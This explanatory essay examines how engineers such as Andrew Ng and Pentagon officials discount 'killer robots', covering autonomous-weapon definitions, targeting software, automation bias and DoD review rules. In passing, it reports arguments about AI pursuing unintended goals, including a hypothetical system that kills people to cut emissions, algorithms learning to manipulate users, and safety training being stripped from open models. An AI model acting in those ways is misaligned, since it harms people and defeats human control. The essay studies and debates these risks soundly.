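# Why AI practitioners and military speakers discount "killer robots" in favour of present technical failures

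## What people mean by "killer robot" and the reasons for discounting it

"Killer robot" is a popular name for a machine that kills people without a person deciding on each killing. The phrase spread from about 2013, when human rights groups began a campaign to ban such weapons. Engineers, company leaders and military officers who speak about AI often dismiss the subject. They say that killer robots are distant or fictional, and that the problem worth discussing is that the AI they already have is unreliable. Whether that is a good answer depends on what the speaker means by the phrase and on which of several different reasons they have for dismissing it.

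### Two meanings of one phrase

"Killer robot" can mean a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has switched it on. It can also mean a machine that turns against people of its own accord, as in the *Terminator* films, where the military software Skynet becomes conscious and tries to wipe out humanity. Conn (2016) observed in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that the public tends to picture the film, while the military has a short definition in mind. The confusion remained in October 2026, when Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of US policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon, and his former colleague Lauren Kahn published *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* with the Council on Foreign Relations. They write that people who believe they are discussing the same systems may be picturing anything from a cruise missile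 that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has argued before diplomats in Geneva for a ban on autonomous weapons, compares them to chess programs in his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Programmers write a chess program, but they do not choose its moves. Once someone starts it, the game soon reaches a position no one has ever seen, and the program calculates from that position which piece to take. Similarly, an autonomous weapon's software calculates what to attack using information from its camera that the operator did not have at launch. Russell writes that this process involves "no evil intent, no self-awareness".

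Narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, such as a chess program, is enough for a weapon of this sort. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it also suits the job better than general-purpose AI. Software on board a weapon needs a few well-bounded functions, and they doubt that a large language model, the general-purpose system behind today's chatbots, would yet add anything except much more testing. A Semafor writer remarked in October 2025 that his robot vacuum cleaner had almost enough technology for an autonomous weapon, though not a very good one.

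Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks, and an AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when it will exist. Researchers who take the danger of a machine revolt seriously mostly have in mind a capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, which does not require it to hate anyone. A machine that turned against people would probably need to be close to AGI, since it would have to make plans and carry them out while people tried to stop it. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years therefore has a reason to think a revolt is remote. That estimate gives them almost no reason to think autonomous weapons are remote, because nobody needs AGI to build one. Russell complains that pictures of Terminators lead the public to treat the weapons as science fiction, and a speaker who dismisses Skynet can easily seem to have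 dismissed the weapons too.

### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The definitions used most often in American arguments come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once an operator has activated it, can "select and engage targets" with no further human input. To engage a target means to attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself to the target.

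How much the operator chooses depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The phrase covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile that an operator sends against one column on one road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find and strike any tank of a given model is autonomous. The difference can lie entirely in how people use the weapon. The department even classes some homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, as long as crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view.

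Officials and reporters more often talk about a "loop", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the directive's classes. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Most drone strikes in Ukraine work this way. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crews of three to six, with a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the attack. The usual example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. According to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person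 could track. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation.

The Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the directive, which includes systems supervised by an operator. Horowitz would drop the "loop" terms altogether. He argues that they imply continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack once they are in the air. He prefers to ask whether an accountable person made an informed decision to use force before the weapon went off.

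### Software that proposes targets, and how it fails

Much military AI is not part of a weapon. A decision-support system, for example, is software that proposes targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Horowitz and Kahn place its use between the decision to begin an operation and the use of particular weapons. Commanders consult it while working out what to hit, then pass the targets they approve to the operators. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (June 2026), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says planners used to ask software how to destroy a given target, but now ask it which targets to attack and with what. A conventional planning staff has many specialists who check one another, Clark says, whereas it is almost impossible to see how the software reached its answer.

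Practitioners who turn from killer robots to present failures usually discuss them in terms of reliability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". It separately defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside those the designers intended. For a commander, the conditions that matter are those of real use. A system that lacks robustness is called brittle. For example, a program that recognises tanks almost perfectly in summer photographs may miss them under snow or mistake lorries covered in netting for tanks, and its summer results would not have revealed the problem. War makes this worse because the enemy is trying to change the conditions. The directive lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations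 on the battlefield" as causes of failure, alongside coding errors.

A human in the loop is supposed to catch such mistakes, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, weakens that protection. Introducing a March 2026 interview with Horowitz in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider describes the real risk as less killer drones than "generals over-trusting their dashboards". Better training for generals may help, but *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, puts most of the burden on system design. It treats brittleness and opacity as design problems, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

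### The argument over definitions in 2026

Decision-support software also set off the latest dispute over the Pentagon's terms. In the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new text.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in the CSIS paper that the updated definition should cover the software that commands weapons. They point out that the existing definition is based on function, yet officials still apply it to the drone or the missile, while the choice of target is moving to programs that combine sensor feeds and assign targets to many drones at once. They would count any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether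 it is in a munition or in software that directs one. Horowitz and Kahn keep the older boundary, saying that decision-support systems "are not weapon systems" because people decide whether to act on their recommendations. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) asks only for an update.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Read literally, the CSIS definition would still exclude a planning tool if a person must approve its every proposal. But Bondar and Mande also say that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader. The hard case between the two is an officer who approves hundreds of proposals too quickly to examine any of them. Whether that approval counts as human intervention depends as much on automation bias as on wording.

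Members of Congress have partly taken up the wider view. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's rules to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, which Clark called a "big change". The Senate's draft, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment, but does not specify what that judgment involves. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the new rules' passage through the full Congress uncertain.

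Diplomats ran into the same difficulty. On 4 September 2026 the Geneva expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it, "in a way that results in loss of life". Aurel Sari examines the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. "Operating together" is looser, and Sari argues that in a network where any of several sensors might supply the data for a strike, each could count as part of a weapon merely because it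 is capable of contributing. The words about loss of life, by contrast, narrow the definition. Russell regards antimissile defences as autonomous but not lethal, since they shoot at missiles, so a ship's gun can be an autonomous weapon under the US definition but fall outside the CCW one, at least until it fires on a crewed aircraft.

### Four grounds for discounting

People who set killer robots aside give four different reasons, often in the same breath, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

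The **feasibility** claim is that nobody can build such a machine soon. If the machine is an autonomous weapon, one well-documented use in combat would refute the claim, while repeated failures in realistic trials by well-funded, motivated developers would support it. Such a weapon can be less reliable than many engineers assume. Russell notes that a self-driving car cannot be allowed mistakes, but a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time is good enough for an army because it can send three. Feasibility also depends heavily on the target. Horowitz finds it much easier to imagine a weapon that reliably recognises enemy ships than one that judges whether a particular person is a combatant.

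Whether autonomous weapons already exist can depend on the definition rather than the evidence. The US Navy has had them for over four decades under the directive's wording, and Russell wrote in 2022 that lethal ones "exist now". But the Congressional Research Service described lethal ones in March 2026 as not yet in widespread development. Bondar and Mande write in one place that no one has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. There is no such record for machines that turn against people, and claims about them rest on forecasts about AGI.

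**Priority** is the claim that present failures do more harm. A count of deaths and mistaken strikes traceable to existing systems would support it, if compared with a reasoned estimate of the harm autonomous weapons would add. Russell disagrees with this emphasis because he thinks the focus on accidental targeting has drawn attention away from how such weapons would change warfare and the balance of power. The argument also assumes that the two problems compete, which they often do not. A brittle target recogniser makes a weapon that acts on its output with nobody checking more dangerous, so evidence of unreliability can be a reason to worry about autonomous weapons sooner.

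**Tractability** is the claim that nothing useful can be done yet. Senator Mike Rounds gave it some support when he told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date six months after its adoption. Early rules that proved irrelevant to later weapons would be stronger evidence. But some measures taken now would still matter later, such as ARI's proposed certificate, which would list a system's known failure modes before the government awards a contract. If oversight is hard to add once a system is in service, that is a reason not to wait. The claim is more plausible for a machine revolt, because nobody knows what the machine would look like, but research on how to control capable systems can proceed without knowing that.

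The **policy** reason for discounting killer robots is that the rules already forbid them. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the department's directive on autonomous weapons a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, says that the drafters left out "in the loop" on purpose and that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. The Congressional Research Service also reports that US policy does not prohibit these weapons. A binding law or treaty would support the claim better, since a president can order the directive rewritten in 90 days, but even an American law would not restrain other armies. A prohibition would help against a machine that disobeys only if people could detect the behaviour and shut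 the system down. The directive does require tests for unanticipated behaviour and a way to deactivate the system.

A speaker can be right on one of these grounds and wrong on another. An engineer may know from experience that image recognition fails too often for use in a crowded city, but wrongly conclude that no army will use it there. An officer may have good reason to spend this year's budget on fixing software that misleads its users, but be wrong that American policy rules out killer robots.

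## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars, 2015

Andrew Ng is one of the engineers most often quoted for discounting killer robots. In February 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, a post he had held since 2014. According to *Andrew Ng* (2015), an interview from that May, he had previously taught AI at Stanford, led the Google Brain project and founded the online education company Coursera.

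A reporter for the news site Fusion asked Andrew Ng about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had been warning that AI might wipe out the human race. Ng replied that he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that crowding and pollution might be killing people on Mars hundreds of years from now, if they had colonised it, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". The article's text survives on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub's notice of it, under the same title, is dated 27 February 2015.

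Ng was talking about machines that turn against people of their own accord. Neither he nor the reporter mentioned weapons, and the words "killer robots" appear only in the headline. The AI researchers' open letter against autonomous weapons came five months later.

### No path to malice, and centuries to go

Ng saw no realistic path from the software he knew to software that would "turn evil". He said that self-driving cars, speech recognition and search engines showed computers were becoming more intelligent, but that most of the people he talked to did not think computers were on the way to sentience or consciousness.

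That answers the danger shown in films better than the one that worried researchers. In December 2023 Ng and Stuart Russell both submitted evidence to a US Senate forum on AI risk. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, called the focus on consciousness a misunderstanding and wrote that "competence is the problem", as it is for a chess player who loses to a better program. He thought social media was an early example of a system pursuing a badly specified goal, because algorithms built to maximise clicks learned to manipulate users. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, argued similarly in September 2026 that even without a bad actor, an AI might derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

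Readers of the forum LessWrong had raised this objection within weeks of the interview. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion from March 2015 ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), one participant wrote that AIs do not turn evil but deviate from their intended programming. Another replied that this was very different from AI taking over the world, and that people got burnt after they learned to use fire, but this did not make fire the most pressing threat to humanity. The reply has some force, because systems commonly deviate from their intended goals, but one that also defeated every attempt to stop it would need abilities that no system had in 2015. Ng was right about the software of the day, but its lack of consciousness was a poor reason to expect later software to be safe.

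The reporter then asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI in 40 years. Ng answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and cited machine translation as evidence. English-to-Chinese systems, he said, had processed nearly all the parallel texts in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. The reporter noted that this did not answer the question. Ng later said evil AI was maybe hundreds of years away, maybe thousands, and added "I don't know".

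The translation example was good evidence that people learn from less data than machines do, but weak evidence about when machines would catch up, because engineers did not have to copy human learning to match human results. By 2023 Russell listed machine translation among the tasks on which deep learning had reached roughly human level. It is arguable whether this progress came from the different ideas Ng had in mind, but it took years rather than centuries. The Fusion article had mentioned Demis Hassabis, who made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google, as a practitioner less relaxed than Ng. According to Russell's statement, Hassabis was saying by 2023 that something like AGI in the next decade would not surprise him.

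Ng himself had also undercut the estimate. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, an answer he wrote on Quora, he said that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Everyone hoped for a breakthrough in other methods, he wrote, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". If so, nobody can be confident that the breakthrough is centuries away.

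### Could anyone have done useful work in 2015?

The Mars comparison depends heavily on tractability. Ng said evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". A year later he was a little more generous, saying he had no objection to a committee studying the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

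One LessWrong participant thought Ng's remark about productive work was accurate even for somebody who had looked into the problem. But the participant added that Ng had not said whether it was worth working on the problem unproductively, and had picked an analogy in which it plainly is not. Overpopulation on Mars could happen only after a landing, a settlement and generations of growth. Everyone would see each stage coming and have decades to plan for the next. A breakthrough in AI might come with much less notice. Another participant summed up the view of MIRI, a research institute concerned with superintelligence, as "uncertainty means we should not be confident we have all the time we need".

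Russell replied in 2023 that it is far better to prepare now and find there was plenty of time than to prepare too late "and find our species at a dead end". This argument holds even if AGI is not close, but only if early work is of some use when it is needed. Researchers who prepare for the wrong kind of machine may waste their effort, and to some extent this happened. Much early thinking about AI safety concerned a system with a fixed goal that its makers had written down. Russell himself observed that large language models do not fit this description, since developers train them to imitate people and cannot tell what objectives the models have picked up.

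Other early work did prove useful. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns from their judgments. Developers later used it to train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Ng later relied on results of this kind. Thubron's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* reports that after the Senate forum Ng tried to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, his evidence to the forum, argues that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm, and that they are very good at avoiding accidental harms. They behave this way largely because developers trained them to. Russell told the same forum that this training is trivially easy to remove from models that anyone can download, so the problem is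 far from solved. Still, researchers were evidently able to work on it productively in 2017, two years after Ng saw no way to.

Ng's recommendations in 2023 are also hard to reconcile with the tractability claim. He asked the senators to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to describe how AI might cause a catastrophe and estimate the odds, the sort of study he had not wanted to join in 2016.

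### Jobs as the nearer problem

In the Fusion interview, Ng said the bigger worry was that smarter machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In March 2016 he predicted that AI "will replace jobs in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income or, since the United States might not be ready for one, paying people to study. A year later, in a Stanford talk reported by Lynch (2017), he complained that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash job displacement, and said Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. In his Quora answer, he also claimed that fear of killer AI was already making leaders "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

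Ng's argument gives priority to a nearer harm, job loss, but he has since largely given up the premise that this harm is serious. In Davos in January 2026 he said that job loss due to AI so far "has been overhyped", as Storyboard18 reported, because many companies were still correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. His newsletter letter of May 2026, *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, opens with the prediction that there will be no "jobpocalypse". He pointed to strong hiring of software engineers, the workers most affected by AI tools, and to American unemployment of 4.3 per cent. He accepted that AI is changing many people's work, sometimes stressfully, but expected more good jobs overall. The job loss he had contrasted with a distant concern was therefore also a forecast, and by his own later account it did not happen on the schedule he gave.

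Ng told the Senate forum that Congress has "limited bandwidth" and that sensational worries might distract it from risky products already on sale. As a counterexample, Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, cites a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act that covers both the misuse and accidents that Ng wants to put first and the loss of control that he dismisses. Listing two risks takes a legislature little effort, though, and regulators with few technical staff might still have to choose which to pursue.

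### How the remark came to be about weapons

Ng repeated the comparison for two years, using different names for the same threat. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes a 2015 version in which he allowed for "a race of killer robots in the far future". On Quora he said not to worry about "AI evil superintelligence", and at Stanford in 2017 he said the same of "evil AI killer robots". In the Stanford News profile *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he explained that general intelligence is what makes people picture "killer robots that might enslave us all".

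At the San Francisco conference in March 2016, however, Ng left out the word "evil": "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." This version is the easiest to quote, and out of context it could equally be about weapons. Campaigners had been calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" for about three years by then, so Ng was partly responsible for the ambiguity.

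Some readers kept the remark's original sense. According to Quotewise, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, took it as the model of what he called the "techno-skeptic position". *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017), a commentary from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US military, departed from that sense. It described an August 2017 letter in which 116 technology leaders urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, then said "Not all observers are as concerned" and gave Ng as the example. Its version of his quotation ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

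In that setting, Ng's opinion about superintelligence becomes an argument against hurrying to regulate weapons. It is a much worse argument about weapons than about superintelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx gun was already decades old, so autonomous weapons were far less remote than cities on Mars. The letter's signatories were worried about the scale of future wars, which Ng's remarks about malice and sentience did not address.

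When Ng and his newsletter, The Batch, wrote about weapons, they treated them as a present concern. *Killer Robots Are Here* (2021) said that "killer robots are already on the march", this time meaning weapons, and warned that the chance of an international ban was shrinking fast. A later article, *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, also said that such weapons "are here" and added that careful design might reduce civilian casualties.

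Ng published *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?* in 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. He explained that he had said little about military AI because he did not want to encourage its spread, and he disclosed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded his early work on deep learning and drone helicopters. He saw "little choice" but to equip democracies, since their enemies would get the technology anyway. He agreed that human judgment must be part of any decision to kill, but doubted that it was enough. Software can push people into accepting a decision, he wrote, just as websites push them into accepting cookies. An operator with little context and little time would probably authorise a strike without real oversight. In this article, Ng treated that problem, known as automation bias, as a reason to take killer robots seriously and to control automated weapons strictly, with review,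 auditing and named people who answer for each use.

Ng's tone on military AI had warmed by February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is 'very glad' Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, says he told an audience of mostly veterans that AI drones would "completely revolutionize the battlefield". He also said that the Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video, had baffled him. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, his newsletter's editorial on the change, argued that refusing to engage with military AI "doesn't make the risks go away".

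### The odds of extinction, and who gains from fear

Ng's conclusion about machines turning against people has changed less than his argument for it. By the time of his Senate statement, he no longer relied on the threat being centuries away. Instead, he roughly estimated the chance that an AI would kill everyone by accident in the next 100 years, for example because it was asked to cut carbon emissions and decided to do so by eliminating people. He put the chance of a leading system going rogue at under 1 in 1,000. He estimated that other systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it less than 1 time in 100, and that it would gain the means to kill everyone less than 1 time in 100. Multiplying these limits gives 1 in 10 million.

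He presented the calculation as an illustration with debatable assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. Raising each of the three figures tenfold gives 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If one leading system went rogue because of a flaw in how companies train their models, its rivals might well share the flaw and be less likely to stop it.

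In the same statement, Ng granted that some of the people who worry are sincere, but argued that others profit from alarm. Large companies, he said, want licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits raise money to fight phantoms, and individuals gain fame and speaking fees. Business Insider reported that he had made the charge against the companies that October in the Australian Financial Review, and covered the public quarrel it set off among leading AI figures in *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). In his letter of May 2026, Ng added a pricing motive. Business software commonly costs $100 to $1,000 per user a year, but a company that claims to replace a $100,000 employee can ask for $10,000.

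Critics can say much the same about reassurance. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports Russell's argument that the technology sector had held up regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens". When Ng made the Mars comparison, he worked for a company that, as he said in 2016, earned a great deal from deep learning in search and advertising. He now leads an AI investment fund, and he welcomed the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill and the end of President Biden's executive order on AI.

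In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was again promoting them for publicity and to shape regulation. The latest wave of warnings began when an Anthropic researcher resigned on 8 September and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Constantin writes that her outlet looked into the posts that followed and found imitation rather than coordination. A researcher who resigns has little to gain from rules that protect a former employer's market, though a post with 150 million views does bring publicity, one of the motives Ng lists.

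Ng's early warnings about jobs are some evidence that he was sincere, since an executive at Baidu had no obvious interest in telling audiences that AI would put them out of work. His 2026 forecast suits the industry better, but the hiring and unemployment figures he cites could explain the change just as well as his investments do.

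## Pentagon leaders on "Terminators", 2016 to 2026

Andrew Ng used "killer robots" to mean a machine revolt, and other people later applied his remark to weapons. In 2016, senior Pentagon officials themselves took the name "Terminator" from the films and used it for weapons they thought their own department, or its enemies, could soon build. The best-known example is General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the American military. In the same years, Arati Prabhakar and Steven Walker, who ran the Pentagon's research agency DARPA one after the other, called AI limited or fragile. Selva did not think there was little to fear, although the three seem to agree on that when they are quoted side by side.

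### Selva's conundrum

The phrase "terminator conundrum" comes from a public talk on 21 January 2016, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, asked whether the Pentagon was neglecting unmanned submarines and trucks. Selva replied that the military could already build autonomous vehicles for air, land and sea, and that this was easier than deciding whether to let such a vehicle attack an enemy. He called that decision the "terminator conundrum" and asked how, if a machine with AI can kill, we know "with certainty what it's going to do".

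O'Hanlon pointed out that a smart sea mine already explodes when it detects a certain sound. Selva called such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent" because an engineer has written the target's signature into the code and testers know precisely what the mine will do. Selva was willing to let a system that learns work out the signature itself and identify a target, but a person then had to decide whether to attack.

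The Pentagon's directive defines autonomy differently. It counts a missile that chooses which tank to hit as autonomous, even if engineers wrote all of its recognition software by hand. Selva would have called that missile robotic, so he could say that the military had not yet built AI that decides to inflict harm, even though the Navy had put the Phalanx gun on its ships decades earlier. A listener using the directive's definition would have misunderstood him.

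Selva used hardly any of the four grounds for discounting that day. He thought the machines were close and that it would be useful to debate "nationally and internationally" whether to cross the line. He mentioned policy only to describe the present, saying that he was leaving none of these decisions to the machine "at this instant". According to Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, the Pentagon's own account of the talk, he expected the world to face the conundrum "sooner rather than later".

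Two statements from Selva in August 2016 appear to contradict each other. Military.com's report of his talk at the think tank CSIS, *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions*, opens with an estimate he passed on from scientists that a weapon able to decide what and when to kill was about a decade away. *Ground Robotics*, a set of slides by Scharre, a specialist in future warfare, quotes Selva as saying that month that a completely robotic system able to decide whether to harm an adversary "is here", though "not terribly refined".

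The two are consistent if the scientists meant a weapon that works well and Selva meant one that works badly. Scharre thought the basic technology for weapons that choose their own targets already existed but was not very sophisticated. Quoting only the decade figure wrongly suggests that Selva doubted such weapons were feasible.

The ten years ended in August 2026. That month the Carnegie Endowment published a study by Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. He complains that pundits have become fixated on "killer robots" when the vast majority of unmanned vehicles in Ukraine are "far from autonomous", and he finds that drones still depend heavily on their pilots. This evidence suggests that the scientists' estimate was a little early for capable drones, but it has no bearing on Selva's remark about crude ones.

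At CSIS, Selva did rely on policy. He said the department spent much time on whether its tools "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy", and he called that a "fairly bright line" that military leaders would not cross. The line is less clear than he made it sound, because an officer who launches a weapon knowing that it will choose among the tanks in a valley has still decided to inflict violence. Selva also acknowledged, in a passage that Scharre quotes, that the department might get "dangerously close to that line" as it adopted new technology.

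He also did not expect other countries to respect the line. He still wanted rules, because until people settle the limits, nobody can tell that a country is on its way to building a Terminator. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing useful can be done yet, since even a rule that some states break lets the others recognise the breach.

Selva came nearest to setting killer robots aside in a later talk at Georgetown University, covered by the trade publication C4ISRNET. He distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which he compared to the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin of the second *Terminator* film. He said the military was not interested in general AI. He then turned straight to weapons, saying the issue was whether somebody would build narrow AI into a system that kills without human intervention, for example by telling it to attack every grey-haired man with a flat-top haircut,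 like himself. "I don't think we need to go there," he added.

Selva dismissed the idea of machines turning against people so that he could discuss weapons that select their own targets, which he treated as a present danger. He again favoured an international convention, though he doubted that anyone could enforce it. But he also warned that if the United States built slow weapons for a fast battlefield, "we're going to get our clock cleaned", a belief that will make it hard for a general to keep a person in every decision.

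### Limited and fragile

Prabhakar spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in 2016. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she thought films about humanoids and everyday uses such as facial recognition had given people the false impression that AI was exploding. She said the best systems could analyse images better than people, but when they are wrong, "they're wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". DARPA was paying for a new generation of AI that would explain its limitations, grasp causes as well as correlations, and apply knowledge from one domain to another. It was also using existing AI to build radar jammers for aircraft. Crews relied on a library of known enemy radar signals, and developing a countermeasure to a new signal could take years, so DARPA wanted a system that could devise one on the spot.

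Her argument is about whether machines with broad, humanlike ability are feasible. Her example is little guide to whether anyone will build autonomous weapons, and if anything it is a reason to worry about them. A supervisor can guard against a tired soldier's mistakes because he has made them himself, but that experience doesn't prepare him for a system that fails in ways no person would. The jammer is not a lethal weapon, but it shows why a military wants software to act without waiting for people.

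Walker was more relaxed about the dangers of AI. "It's not one of those things that keeps me up at night," he told the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius in December 2018. He called AI "a very fragile capability" and said that at the Pentagon "we don't see machines doing anything by themselves". He thought general AI was a long way off, even with the research his agency was then funding. pbokelly's blog post *DARPA head on AI dangers* (2018) reproduces the remarks from the newspaper.

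Walker also relied on feasibility, but he combined a claim about general AI with one about machines that do things by themselves. General AI and a machine revolt may well have seemed remote in 2018, but machines that did things by themselves were already in service. Scharre had counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that could fire on their own under human supervision, including the American Patriot and Aegis systems. Walker probably meant machines that learn, as Selva had. But whether the software learned its targets or an engineer entered them matters little to someone deciding whether to worry about autonomous weapons.

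DARPA explained more fully what it meant by "fragile" on 1 May 2019, when Walker and his deputy, Peter Highnam, met a group of reporters (transcript in Defense Writers Group, 2019). Highnam said that machine learning lacked "robust underpinnings" and that nobody could yet use it on its own where safety was critical. A system might work well with the data and sensors it knew, but in a different context "all bets are off". He wanted systems that could monitor themselves and report when they were operating outside familiar conditions. DARPA had committed $2 billion over five years to AI research, with robustness as one of three aims.

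Highnam's remark, unlike Walker's, leaves the question of danger open, because an army at war can ignore an engineer's advice that a technology is not ready for unsupervised use. Highnam and Prabhakar argued for working on present failures first. They could argue this without claiming that the weapons were far away, and they mostly avoided that claim.

### How the Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon

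Officials who say that policy already addresses the matter usually mean Directive 3000.09, which bans nothing. Its main safeguard is two reviews by senior officials, and Department of Defense rules specify which weapons must go through them.

The first step is to determine whether the weapon needs senior review. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or unarmed vehicles, so O'Hanlon's example of a mine falls outside it. Among the weapons it does cover, semi-autonomous ones need no senior review. Neither does a supervised autonomous weapon that fires only at materiel (objects rather than people) to protect a base or a crewed ship or vehicle from a sudden or massed attack. The Phalanx in automatic mode is one example. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and another covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Any other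 autonomous weapon needs senior review unless an earlier approval already covers it.

The first review comes before formal development, when the department commits itself to a design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Selva's post in 2016) must all approve. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must be able to finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended or, if it can't, break off or request further instructions. The sponsors also need a preliminary legal opinion and a plan for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

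A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. Sponsors, who needed only plans for the first review, must now provide evidence. Tests must have assessed how reliable the weapon is in realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. Operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Someone must keep monitoring the surroundings and the data for changes that might cause failures, and lawyers review the weapon again.

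An approved weapon must go back through both reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. "Substantially" will be hard to apply to software that developers retrain every few weeks. The directive also sets no maximum error rate, so the officials decide what is acceptable. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as getting the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

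Any of the reviewing officials may also ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the separate testing rules, so a weapon that skips the reviews should still have gone through trials.

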